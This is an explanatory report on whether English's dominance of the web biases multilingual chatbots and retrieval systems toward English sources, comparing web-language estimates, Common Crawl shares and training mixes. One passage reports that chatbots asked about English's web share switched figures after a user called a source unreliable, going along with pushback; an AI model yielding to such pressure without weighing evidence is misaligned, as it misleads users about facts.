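# Does the dominance of English on the web bias multilingual language models toward English sources?

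## What an English bias would mean and how it could arise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, much of it gathered from the web. A multilingual model can answer questions in dozens of languages, but English is by far the most common language on the web, and the collections that developers build from it can contain an even larger share of English. Many chatbots now also search the web before they reply and link to what they find, so a person who asks in Hindi or Swahili may get an answer based on English pages. Some researchers think this happens because the models favour English, while others think the models cite mostly English sources because most of the available sources are in English.

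### How a multilingual model answers

For example, in February 2026 Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots, in Hindi, when and where a Lamborghini had crashed on VIP Road in Kanpur, India (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They took the question from a BBC Hindi article published the same day and gave the chatbots five possible answers.

A model can answer some questions from what it learned in training. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how texts continue, and those numbers come to reflect facts that many texts repeat. If a Hindi speaker asks which state Kanpur is in, a model can answer without consulting a document, and it then has none to cite. The training data of all six chatbots ended before the crash happened, so they had to look up information about it.

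This way of looking things up is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A system searches a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. In multilingual RAG, the documents are in several languages. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) describe the usual stages in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*. The system first needs a search query. It can use the question as typed, have a language model reword it, or translate it into English, which is called English pivoting.

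A program called the retriever then fetches candidate passages. It turns the query and every passage in the collection into long lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how similar its list is to the query's. The passages' lists don't depend on the query, so the retriever can compute them in advance and search millions of passages quickly. A multilingual retriever should produce similar lists for texts with the same meaning, so that a Hindi report of the crash and its English translation score about the same.

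The reranker then reads the question and one passage together and gives the pair a single score. This captures more of the meaning but is far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the retriever's candidates. In a typical set-up, used in *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025), the retriever fetches 20 passages and the reranker keeps five, so each English passage it keeps takes a place that another passage could have filled. The generator, the language model itself, reads the question with those five passages and writes the answer.

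### Where English could gain ground

An imbalance could enter or grow at any stage between the web page and the citation, starting with crawling. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose free archive of web pages many developers train on, cannot save the whole web, so it gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, meaning sites that are few links away from other sites. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that this measure varies with a site's language. A crawler located in the United States will also often receive the English version of a page that exists in several languages.

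Developers then discard much of what the crawl collected. They commonly use classifiers, small programs that score each page for quality, and many of these were trained on English examples. Some favour English pages, as one would expect, but Ostendorff found that one called DCLM scores non-English sites much higher than English ones. It is therefore necessary to check which languages each filtering step favours.

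The text that survives goes into a model's training mix, which contains different languages in different proportions. These proportions affect which facts the model can recall, so it may recall almost nothing about an event that only Hindi pages describe. They also affect how well retrievers, rerankers and generators process each language. A retriever trained on little Hindi may score the BBC Hindi article too low because it represents Hindi text poorly.

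The search index, the stored collection in which a system looks for documents, can have a different mix of languages from the training data. Some systems search only pages in the query language, the language in which the user asks, so a Hindi question retrieves no English pages. This is a serious drawback for low-resource languages, those with little digital text, because the answer may exist only in another language, as *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out. English pivoting favors English sources instead. An English query about the Kanpur crash tends to match English reports, so much of the selection happens before the system scores any passage.

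Ranking passages and writing the answer can each fail independently. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) describes a retriever that ranks irrelevant passages in English or the query language above the passage with the answer, so the generator answers wrongly or not at all. It also describes a generator that receives the right passage but uses one in the query language or in Latin script instead. An English report of the Kanpur crash that leaves out the hour could also lead to a wrong answer, because Suzgun and colleagues wrote their wrong options so that a chatbot working from a related but different article would tend to pick one of them.

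A model can also take the hour of the crash from a Hindi passage but cite an English one. Some citations do not support the sentence at all, and Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) had to filter these out before they could measure anything in *Linguistic Nepotism*. Counting the languages of cited pages is therefore a better guide to what the reader sees than to what the model used.

Small biases at successive steps multiply, so the combined bias can be large even if no single step would look drastic in an audit. Suppose a subject starts with equal numbers of English and Hindi pages, and each of four steps (crawling, indexing, retrieving, reranking) makes an English page 1.5 times as likely to get through as a Hindi one. After all four steps, the ratio of English to Hindi pages is 1.5⁴, or about five to one, and English makes up 84% of the remaining pages.

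### Preference and availability

English preference is a tendency to choose an English document over an equally useful one in another language. Same-language preference is a tendency to choose documents written in the language of the query. In the availability effect, English sources appear more often because more of the relevant material exists in English, even if the system has neither preference. If forty outlets had covered the Kanpur crash in English and ten in Hindi, a system that drew reports at random would cite an English one four times out of five.

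*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) attributes a lopsided ranking to one of two causes. Either the better evidence really is concentrated in certain languages, or the reranker fails to identify good evidence in the others. Here, "preference" refers only to the second cause and does not imply anything like a wish. For example, a reranker that processes Hindi badly will rank good Hindi passages too low, and the resulting list will look like favouritism.

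The same distinction appears in older work on search engines. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied political searches on Twitter and separated three quantities. Input bias is the average leaning of all the items relevant to a query, which is what a user would see if the system showed relevant items at random. Output bias is the leaning of the ranked list, with extra weight for items near the top. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias. If "leans Democratic" is replaced with "is in English", input bias corresponds to availability and ranking bias to preference. Calculating ranking bias requires access to the input, though, and a commercial chatbot does not normally show outsiders the candidate passages it discarded.

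A preference for English also has to be separated from a preference for the language of the question. English questions cannot be used for this, because an English passage is also in the language of the question. Suppose a system scores each passage by its usefulness *r*, plus a bonus *a* if the passage is in English and a bonus *b* if it is in the language of the question. For an English question, an English passage scores *r + a + b* and an equally useful passage in any other language scores *r*, so an experimenter can measure only the sum *a + b*. For a Hindi question, equally useful passages score *r + a* in English, *r + b* in Hindi and *r* in French. The difference between the English and French scores is then *a*, and the difference between the Hindi and French scores is *b*.

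Real systems are more complicated, since a model may also read French better than Hindi, but the same reasoning applies. This is why Ki and colleagues, who used English questions in their main experiment, ran a separate test with questions in eight other languages.

Same-language preference is not obviously a fault. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLAIRE* that users legitimately want it, because people can check a source only if they can read it. Their language preference rate is the share of questions for which a retriever scores the query-language version of the right passage above every translation of it. The reranker in *LAMAR* (2026) is designed to put the query-language version first. Yang, Jänich and colleagues (2024), in *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval*, start instead from the principle that equally relevant documents should on average appear at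 the same rank whatever their language. A system that always puts Hindi first for Hindi questions does well on Jang's measure and badly on Yang's. Both measures penalize the case that matters most here, in which a system regularly ranks English passages above their Hindi equivalents when the question is in Hindi.

### Three yardsticks for calling a result biased

Whether a system's citations are biased toward English depends on what share of them one thinks should be in English, so a full record of the citations is not enough to decide. The obvious benchmarks are the share of people who speak English, the share of available documents that are in English, and the share of English documents among those that answer the question.

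A hypothetical chatbot cites ten pages, eight of them in English. English makes up 70% of its index but 40% of the useful passages, those that answer users' questions, and 20% of its users speak English. The last column of the table shows the verdicts if the chatbot had cited five English pages instead.

| Yardstick | English share expected | Eight of ten citations in English | Five of ten citations in English |
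|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 20% | 60 points too many | 30 points too many |
| Documents in the index | 70% | 10 points too many | 20 points too few |
| Passages that answer the question | 40% | 40 points too many | 10 points too many |

Eight English citations out of ten are weak evidence of bias relative to the index, because ten independent random draws from an index that is 70% English would include eight or more English pages about 38% of the time. Ten such draws from the useful passages would include eight or more English ones about 1% of the time. If the chatbot cited five English sources instead, it would cite too little English relative to the index but still too much by the other two measures.

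Using each language's share of speakers as the baseline addresses whose languages get represented, but a search system cannot return pages that nobody has written. Using each language's share of the index avoids that problem, but it means treating any existing imbalance in the index as correct. The index share can also be irrelevant to a question about Kanpur, for example, if the index is 70% English because of millions of pages that have nothing to do with the city.

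The organisers of a 2022 search competition faced the same conflict over the regions and genders represented in Wikipedia articles. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) explains that matching Wikipedia's existing shares would reward systems for reproducing its gaps, while requiring equal shares would ignore real differences in relevance. For regions, the organisers averaged the share among relevant documents and the share of world population, and called this a compromise. For the invented chatbot, with speakers in place of population, the same method would set a target of 30% English, which neither share supports by itself.

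Yang and colleagues object to using target shares at all, because a system can come closer to one by promoting irrelevant documents in the right language. Their own measure compares ranks only among equally relevant documents, using a statistical test to check whether rank depends on language. The test needs enough documents, however, and will rarely detect unfair treatment when a question has only three relevant passages.

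The share of useful passages is the best of the three yardsticks for deciding whether a model prefers English, because it comes closest to controlling for availability, but it is also the hardest to measure. Benchmarks mark a gold passage, the one known to contain the correct answer. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a benchmark many of these studies share, the gold passages are overwhelmingly from English Wikipedia. A Hindi passage with the same answer may therefore not be counted as useful. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by sorting the retrieved passages by language, having a generator answer from each language's best five, and crediting whichever language yields the best answer. But this measures usefulness to one particular generator, and a generator that reads English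 best will tend to answer best from English passages.

*Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) argues that the language of a question should not affect a person's access to information. A system with no language preference could still fail this standard. For example, it could serve Hindi speakers badly if the pages they need do not exist or are not in its index.

### What each kind of study can test

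Counts of web pages by language, and audits of the collections used for training and search, measure availability. They show how much English a system is likely to encounter, but not which sources it would choose. Experiments with matched documents can detect preference. The researcher shows a model the same passage in two languages, so a difference in how the model treats the two versions points to language. Asking questions in several languages can also identify the kind of preference. These experiments cannot measure how often a model faces such a choice in practice, because the researcher supplies both versions. One version is also often a machine translation, and if the translation is poor, the model may appear to prefer a language when it is responding to the quality of the text.

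Retrieval benchmarks have a retriever search a large collection, which is closer to real use, but they confound preference with availability when most of the gold passages are in English. Logs of search agents (models that run a series of searches on their own before answering) record the language of each query, which the agent chooses before any results are ranked. Audits of deployed chatbots record what users receive. Suzgun and colleagues could record each chatbot's answer to the Kanpur question and the pages it cited, but not the pages it rejected. An audit can therefore establish that citations lean toward English, but not whether preference or availability is responsible.

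Researchers have to test separately whether the training mix causes the bias. They can train models on different mixes and compare them, but this is expensive, so the models are usually small. They can also look inside a trained model for the point at which it selects one document over another. This shows where the selection happens, but only changing the mix can show whether the mix caused it.

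## How much of the web is in English

The two best-known estimates of English's share of the web differ by a factor of more than two. W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* (2026) found English on 49.7% of websites on 30 June 2026. W3Techs is a commercial service that surveys the technologies websites use, including their languages. OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) puts English at about 20% of web content. OBDILCI, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet, is a civil-society organisation led by Daniel Pimienta. If half of a chatbot's citations were in English, that would match English's share of the web under the first estimate but be about two and a half times its share under the second.

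### The count of websites

According to its *Technologies Overview*, W3Techs surveys "many millions" of sites, leaving out duplicates and sites without meaningful content. It counts each site once, whatever its size, and doesn't count subdomains separately, so all the blogs on wordpress.com count as one site.

English is more common on the most popular sites. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) found English on 47.8% of the million highest-ranked sites in May 2026, 52.8% of the top 10,000 and 59.8% of the top 1,000. A crawler or search engine that favours prominent sites will therefore collect more English than one that samples sites evenly.

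The yearly figures come from W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The table also includes three other languages because they help explain the peak in 2022.

| January | English | German | Japanese | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.6% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 53.9% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 2017 | 52.3% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
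| 2018 | 51.2% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 2019 | 54.0% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 56.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 2021 | 60.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 63.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 57.7% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 2024 | 52.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 49.3% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 49.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

German's share fell by two thirds in three years and then recovered nearly all of that loss. The cause was probably a change in the sample or in how W3Techs identified languages, since German websites are unlikely to have disappeared and returned on that scale. The series is therefore a poor guide to whether English's share is rising or falling.

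When a site can use several technologies in a category, such as programming languages, W3Techs' percentages add up to more than 100%. Its language percentages for February 2026 add up to 100.0%, so W3Techs in effect counts each site under one language, even if the site offers several.

### The estimate from speakers

OBDILCI derives its 20% from a model, without counting pages. In *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*, Pimienta, Blanco and Müller de Oliveira (2023) start from the observation that a language's share of web content has rarely been less than half, or more than one and a half times, its share of internet users. They take this as a sign of an economic law by which governments, businesses and individuals produce content roughly in proportion to the number of people online who can read it.

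The model first estimates how many internet users speak each language. For each country, it multiplies the number of speakers, including second-language speakers, by the percentage of the population that is online, and it adds up the results for all countries. To estimate each language's share of content, it then adjusts the language's share of users up or down with other indicators, including web traffic, social network subscriptions, online shopping and the number of popular applications that offer the language in their menus. In the July 2025 version, English has 15.48% of internet users and an adjustment factor of 1.30, which gives 20.1% of content. Chinese has 17.57% of users and a factor of 1.08, which gives 19.0%.

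OBDILCI gives these results an interval of ±20% of the estimate, so the English share could be between 16% and 24%. Pimienta and colleagues call the interval "an empirical estimation not sustained through any statistic computation", and OBDILCI's *Main Project* states that the model "cannot really be considered as a measurement".

A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes the relationship between speakers and content that one might want to learn from it. Nearly all its inputs are national statistics, which it converts into language shares using numbers of speakers, so it tends to produce a high estimate for a widely spoken language whether or not the content exists. Earlier versions also used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. The researchers dropped this input because some languages have far more articles than their presence online would suggest, but it was the input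 closest to a count of actual text.

### A crawl of the most visited sites

In April 2026, OBDILCI published a direct measurement of the languages used on the web. Its program, MECILDI, visits random samples of sites from Tranco, a list researchers maintain of the million most visited sites. It detects each site's language and looks for versions in other languages. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) put English at 22%.

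The program adds up the language versions that all the sites offer and calculates the share that are in English. OBDILCI calls this share a percentage of web pages, but the program does not count pages, so an English version with 10,000 pages has the same weight as a French version of the same site with ten.

Counting each language version of a site separately explains most of the gap with W3Techs. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) reports that 33.7% of sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. Out of 100 sites, 66.3 have one version and 33.7 average seven, for a total of about 302 versions (66.3 + 33.7 × 7). If 22% of these are English, about 66 of the 100 sites offer English, since a site has at most one English version.

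The table splits the 100 sites by type and assumes, for simplicity, that every multilingual site includes English. The last column also assumes that 16 of the 34 multilingual sites have an English home page.

| Type of site | Sites | Language versions | English versions | Sites with an English home page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| One other language | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
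| Multilingual | 34 | 236 | 34 | 16 |
| All sites | 100 | 302 | 66 | 48 |

A survey that assigns each site the language of its home page would find 48% English, almost exactly the 47.8% that W3Techs reports for the top million sites. A survey that counts every language version separately would find 66 English versions out of 302, or 22%. The results differ because a seven-language site that opens in English counts as one English site in the first survey, but as one English version out of seven in the second. The home-page figure also depends on how many multilingual sites open in English, and could range from 32% to 66% for the same set of websites.

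Both numbers can be correct for the top million sites, and neither measures how much text there is. For a search system, the 66% may matter more than either of them. It means an English reader can use about two thirds of the most visited sites. When a site is multilingual, the system may have to choose between an English page and its translation, and that choice could reveal a preference.

### Disputed details

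OBDILCI also blames the gap on W3Techs' method, which it says reads only home pages. Many sites in other languages have some English there, such as an abstract or a few buttons, and OBDILCI suspects in *English@Web* that W3Techs classifies some of these sites as English. This would inflate the English share, but OBDILCI may be mistaken about the method. W3Techs says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that in most cases it goes beyond the home page, "visiting a few sample pages". OBDILCI also believes that W3Techs surveys only the Tranco list, while W3Techs says it uses Tranco only to break down its results by popularity. W3Techs hasn't described its language detection in enough detail for outsiders to check its error rate.

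The evidence of an error is stronger for Chinese, which has only 1.1% of sites in the W3Techs data. OBDILCI's researchers checked a sample of Chinese sites by hand and found that half had a hidden label that wrongly gave their language as English. A survey that relied on such labels would miss many Chinese sites, but nobody outside W3Techs knows whether W3Techs relies on them.

Pimienta and colleagues propose a formula for correcting the W3Techs figure:

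*P′* = (*P* − *Err*) / *R*

Here *P* is the published English share, *Err* is the share of sites wrongly classified as English, and *R* is the average number of language versions per site. In April OBDILCI declared the formula confirmed because 56% divided by 3 is about 22%, but the quotient is about 19%, and W3Techs' own 47.8% for the top million would give only 16%. The formula is exact only if *P* is the share of sites that offer an English version. W3Techs' share is smaller because it does not count a bilingual site that opens in German as English, so the formula overcorrects.

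### How firm the 22% is

OBDILCI gives the April figure a 99% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and other sources of uncertainty are larger.

The first version of MECILDI detects only the most standard way of marking translations, the hreflang tag, which lists a page's other language versions. OBDILCI believes that 40% of multilingual sites use it and scales its results up to allow for the rest. According to OBDILCI's *Main Project 2*, the June 2026 run found the tag on 14.9% of sites and reported 37.3% as multilingual (14.9% divided by 0.4). When OBDILCI varied the 40% widely, its estimate of English's share stayed between 20% and 27%.

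But the method also assumes that sites without the tag have as many languages as sites with it. This seems doubtful, because a company that runs a site in a dozen languages has more reason to use the tag than a small firm with a bilingual site. If the untagged multilingual sites had two languages each instead of seven, 100 sites would hold about 201 versions. With 66 of them still in English, the English share would be 33%. In an earlier check, OBDILCI's researchers went through 1,000 Tranco sites by hand and also found fewer versions per site, about two instead of three. OBDILCI lists 29% English for that study.

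MECILDI also failed to process 46.9% of the sites in the June run. Some no longer existed, 16.3% blocked the program, and on 10% it could not detect a language. The published shares are based on the remaining 53.1%. Among those sites, English made up 20.1% of language versions, and 67.5% of sites had an English version, close to the 66% calculated above. An April run found an English version on 57.9% of sites, which does not fit OBDILCI's other April figures.

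The 22% figure applies only to the million most visited sites, and OBDILCI itself calls extending it to the whole web "a nonsense". Tranco, the list of those sites, covers European languages much better than Asian ones. Chinese accounts for 2.8% of language versions in Tranco but 19% in OBDILCI's model.

For the whole web, however, the two sides' estimates are incompatible. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of all sites are multilingual, with five languages each, which makes 160 language versions per 100 sites. If 20% of these versions are English, only 32 sites in 100 offer English. But W3Techs lists English as the main language of about half of all sites, and the data company Dataprovider found 51% in a survey of 99 million sites in January 2023. Every site that is mainly in English offers English, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. If half of all sites are mainly in English, at least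 50 of the 160 versions, or 31%, are English. Dataprovider left out most of the world's countries, and both companies may misclassify some sites, but these errors would have to be large to bring the share down to 20%.

Two other surveys found shares in between. Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, reported 26.3% English in June 2023 and claimed to have checked 12 billion pages. That would make it the closest thing to a real page count, but the company did not reply to OBDILCI's repeated requests for its method. Researchers at the Ionian University in Greece found 28.4%, but they studied about 100,000 sites on the national domains of EU countries, so their figure is weak evidence about Asia or the Americas. The evidence supports only a range of 20% to about a third for the English share of language versions.

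### India as a test of the model

Later measurements give more reason to doubt that the amount of web content in a language follows its number of speakers. OBDILCI's *The desertic web of indigenous, vernacular, local or minority languages* (2026) applied MECILDI to national and regional domains, including India's .in. English made up 73.0% of language versions on .in and Hindi 3.8%, although 42% of India's population speaks Hindi. Ten other Indian languages together made up 3.2%.

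OBDILCI's model gives Hindi almost exactly the same share of the entire web, 3.8%. Some Hindi sites use .com addresses, but it is hard to see how Hindi could be as common worldwide as on India's own domain. Most other local languages were no more common on local sites. Guarani, which 88% of Paraguayans speak, appeared on 0.26% of Paraguayan sites. Basque and Catalan were the main exceptions. OBDILCI had expected low values, but not this low, and published them although they count against its model.

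OBDILCI has a stake in the dispute. The French government's language office and the international organisation of French-speaking countries fund MECILDI, and both have an interest in showing that the web is multilingual. OBDILCI's *A peer-review publication says English domination on the Web a half-truth* calls the claim that English has steadily made up more than half of web content "a lie, or more diplomatically said, a half-truth". The 2023 description of the model went through peer review, while the MECILDI paper was still under review in September 2026. W3Techs has no obvious stake in the result, but it has never submitted its method to peer review.

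### From half of websites to half of content

The common claim that over half of digital content is not in English probably comes from W3Techs, whose figure for English fell below 50% in January 2025, to 49.3%. If so, the claim applies a figure for websites to all digital content. The claim is also true by OBDILCI's estimate, which puts the non-English share much higher, at four fifths.

People once cited the same series for the opposite claim. In 2022, near the peak, DataReportal's *Digital 2022* (2022) reported that more than 63% of the top 10 million websites used English. Pimienta (2022), in *Resource*, complained that the statistics portal Statista used W3Techs' figure that year under the headline that English is the internet's universal language. Kupfer, in *A more inclusive Internet for who?*, put English at "over half of all written content online", and Fortune (2025) said in an article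 on AI that roughly half of all web content is in English, but a count of sites supports neither claim.

Chatbots repeat the figure too. In June 2026, Pimienta asked 11 AI applications, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, what percentage of web pages are in English (*A meta conversation with AI*, 2026). By Pimienta's account, all 11 first answered 50% and referred to W3Techs, which counts sites rather than pages. This simplifies Gemini's first answer, which gave 50% for sites and 20% for content. Five or six of the 11 (the write-up gives both numbers) also mentioned OBDILCI or the lack of consensus.

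Pimienta then told the chatbots that W3Techs was unreliable and asked for more scientific sources. All of them agreed, and most switched to 20%. This is a case report by an interested party, and the later answers are weak evidence for OBDILCI's figure because chatbots tend to go along with a user who pushes them. In a second conversation, this time in French, DeepSeek rejected OBDILCI as pseudo-academic. The first answers are more informative, since they suggest that a widely repeated number can dominate what chatbots report even when a competing estimate is available. This could happen in any language.

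### Speakers and uncounted material

About 1.5 billion people speak English as a first or second language, according to OBDILCI, which takes the number from the language catalogue Ethnologue. That is nearly a fifth of the world's population. Many people speak more than one language, and if each person counts once for every language they speak, English has 14.1% of the total. This share is the better comparison for language versions, since a multilingual site also counts once per language. English's share of the web is then roughly one and a half times its share of speakers using the 22% measured on popular sites, and three and a half times using W3Techs' 49.7%.

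Hindi is underrepresented on the web in both counts. It has 5.7% of speakers by the same method, but 0.9% of language versions in OBDILCI's June crawl and less than 0.1% of sites in the W3Techs data. Someone who asks a chatbot in Hindi about a local event is therefore likely to face a shortage of Hindi pages, even if the chatbot has no preference for English.

Neither organisation counts private groups, messages, posts that require a login, text inside phone apps or speech in videos. OBDILCI's model does use subscriptions to social networks and video services, but only as a sign of how active a country's population is online. A language that people use mainly in voice messages and videos can therefore look almost absent from the web, and a search system that covers only public text will not find that material either. These counts also do not describe the text used to train language models,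 which depends on collections such as Common Crawl that have yet another mix of languages.

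## How much of the training and search material is in English

About 41% of the pages in Common Crawl's archive are in English. W3Techs puts the English share of websites at half, while OBDILCI estimates that 20% of web content is in English. English can make up a much larger share of a model's training data than of the crawl, because developers filter the crawl, add other sources and decide how often to use each language.

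Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the Common Crawl archive.

### Common Crawl by language

Common Crawl releases a new archive about once a month and publishes the share of each language in it. The figures given with a date below are for March 2026 and come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages. The Russian figure comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which used a crawl with slightly more English (42.1%). The Hindi figure is older and comes from *Chitrakshara* (2026). The ranges come from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

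| Language | Share of pages | Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | March 2026 |
| Russian | 6.5% | Date not given |
| German | 5.98% | March 2026 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | March 2026 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | March 2026 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | March 2026 |
| French | 4.61% | March 2026 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | March 2026 |
| Polish | 2.04% | March 2026 |
| Italian, Dutch | Over 1% each | Date not given |
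| Hindi | About 0.2% | Older crawls |
| Bengali | 0.1% to 1% | Date not given |
| Swahili | Under 0.1% | Date not given |

English had slipped only slightly by July, to 40.58%, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

German and Japanese are more overrepresented in the crawl than English, relative to their numbers of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. English's share of pages is 2.3 times its share of speakers, compared with 3.6 times for German and 3.7 times for Japanese. The ratio is 0.4 for Chinese and less than 0.2 for Arabic. The crawl therefore overrepresents the languages of several rich countries, and English stands out mainly because it has so many speakers.

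Some of the English share comes from the settings of Common Crawl's crawler. Each request it sends includes a header specifying English content, so a multilingual site that honours the header returns its English version. Common Crawl regards English as overrepresented in its archive, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

The imbalance is much smaller in news. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.357 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, from August 2016 to April 2026. Of these, 506.8 million (37%) are in English and 20.1 million (1.5%) are in Hindi. That is about 25 English articles for every Hindi one, compared with roughly 200 English pages per Hindi page in the general crawl. For a question about a road accident in Kanpur, the news ratio is probably the better guide to what a search system could find.

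### Errors in the language labels

Common Crawl identifies languages with a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2). According to the description of Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, CLD2 can recognise 160 languages and returns up to three for each page. The published shares count only the first language and exclude PDFs and other non-HTML formats, which Common Crawl doesn't run through CLD2.

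*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such programs are wrong. Volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked up web text in languages they knew, producing a benchmark of 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The research team, which included Common Crawl staff, ran eight detectors on it and gave each an F1 score from 0 to 100. A detector scores well for a language if it finds most of the lines in that language and seldom mislabels other lines as that language.

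CLD2 averaged 79.3 on the 68 benchmark languages it covers, the best result of any detector that covered more than a few dozen. Its average over all 109 languages was 49.5, because every language it can't recognise counts as zero. On FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, it scored 87.8, although over a larger set of covered languages.

Many language-detection errors involve short fragments full of names. GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, labelled an English line of football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) lists another error, in which a detector labelled an English reference to an article on Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

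Mistakes like these can greatly inflate the figure for a rare language while hardly affecting the figure for English. In a combined test on 76 languages, CLD2's average false positive rate was 0.2%, which means that for a typical language, it wrongly applied that language's label to two in every thousand lines written in other languages. At that rate, a language that makes up 0.05% of web pages would have four mislabelled pages for each real one, and its published share would be five times the true share. The same rate would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the English share.

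The true rate of mislabelling varies a great deal between languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation of Common Crawl's statistics, lists Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages in a later 2026 crawl. With a share that small, CLD2 can't be mislabelling many pages as Gujarati, probably because the language has its own script. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so CLD2 is more likely to mislabel other pages as Swahili.

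CommonLID doesn't provide a correction for the 41%. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to choose the texts, so the benchmark lacks text that no detector recognised. They also removed most English-looking lines from the material in other languages. They scored detectors on single lines, whereas CLD2 labels whole pages and so has more text to work with.

### What developers publish about their training mixes

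OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is still the usual example of an English-dominated model. Its training text was 92.6% English, 1.8% French and 1.5% German, according to *PRISM* (2026). Meta reported in 2023 that Llama 2's training data was 89.7% English. Another 8.4% had no identifiable language, partly because some of it was code, so English made up about 98% of the rest. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta gave only broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

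A language model's training data doesn't have to be mostly English. The training collection for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was 30% English, 16.2% Chinese, 12.9% French and 10.8% Spanish.

Newer models cover more languages, but their developers often publish less about each language's share of the training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) in 119 languages and dialects but did not publish the share of each. Apertus (2025), a Swiss model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Its developers reported that about 40% of the data was in languages other than English, which leaves at most about 60% for English.

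The most detailed recent figures come from *MrBERT* (2026), which lists the number of training tokens for each language. Of 6.11 trillion tokens, 4.12 trillion (67.4%) are English, and the share is about 70% when code and mathematics are excluded. MrBERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. Developers use encoders to build retrievers and classifiers, so MrBERT's training mix is not direct evidence of what chatbots are trained on.

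OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the language shares of the training data for their current leading models. GPT-3's figure of 92.6% English is a poor basis for claims about ChatGPT today, because the English share could have fallen substantially since then.

### Why the share changes between crawl and training

The amount of text a model sees in a language depends on four quantities:

*tokens seen* = *pages crawled* × *fraction kept* × *tokens per page* × *number of repetitions*

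A difference in any of these factors changes the English share. If developers keep English pages at twice the rate of other pages, and nothing else differs, the English share rises from 41% to 58% (0.82 / (0.82 + 0.59)). For English to reach MrBERT's 67.4%, each crawled English page would need to contribute about three times as many tokens as the average for everything else in the mix.

Ostendorff found that quality filters can raise or lower the English share, depending on the classifier. For low-resource languages, it is also hard to define what a filter should treat as good text, because there are few clean examples. Common Crawl describes a 2026 project that used translated synthetic data to train a filter for six of these languages. The filter may well remove a lot of junk, but it could also favour pages that read like translations.

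Poor processing can also leave less usable text than the page count suggests. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a large multilingual web collection, after its makers had cleaned it. Exact duplicates made up 17.3% of the documents, and 56.1% contained garbled characters. Discarding both groups would remove between 56% and 73% of the documents, depending on how much the groups overlap. Repairing the characters would save many of them, but that takes work specific to the language.

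Aggressively removing duplicate pages can reduce English's share of the training data, because English has many copied pages too. Whether this helps or hurts small languages depends on which languages have more copies, and developers seldom report that.

Books, scientific papers and code usually add more English to the training data. No count covers all the additional sources developers use, but the datasets on Hugging Face give some idea. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 57.4% of the material there by volume is English only, and another 29.8% is in several languages including English. English-only datasets also account for 79.4% of all downloads, but 67.6% of those in the 30 days before the November 2025 count, so demand may be shifting towards multilingual data.

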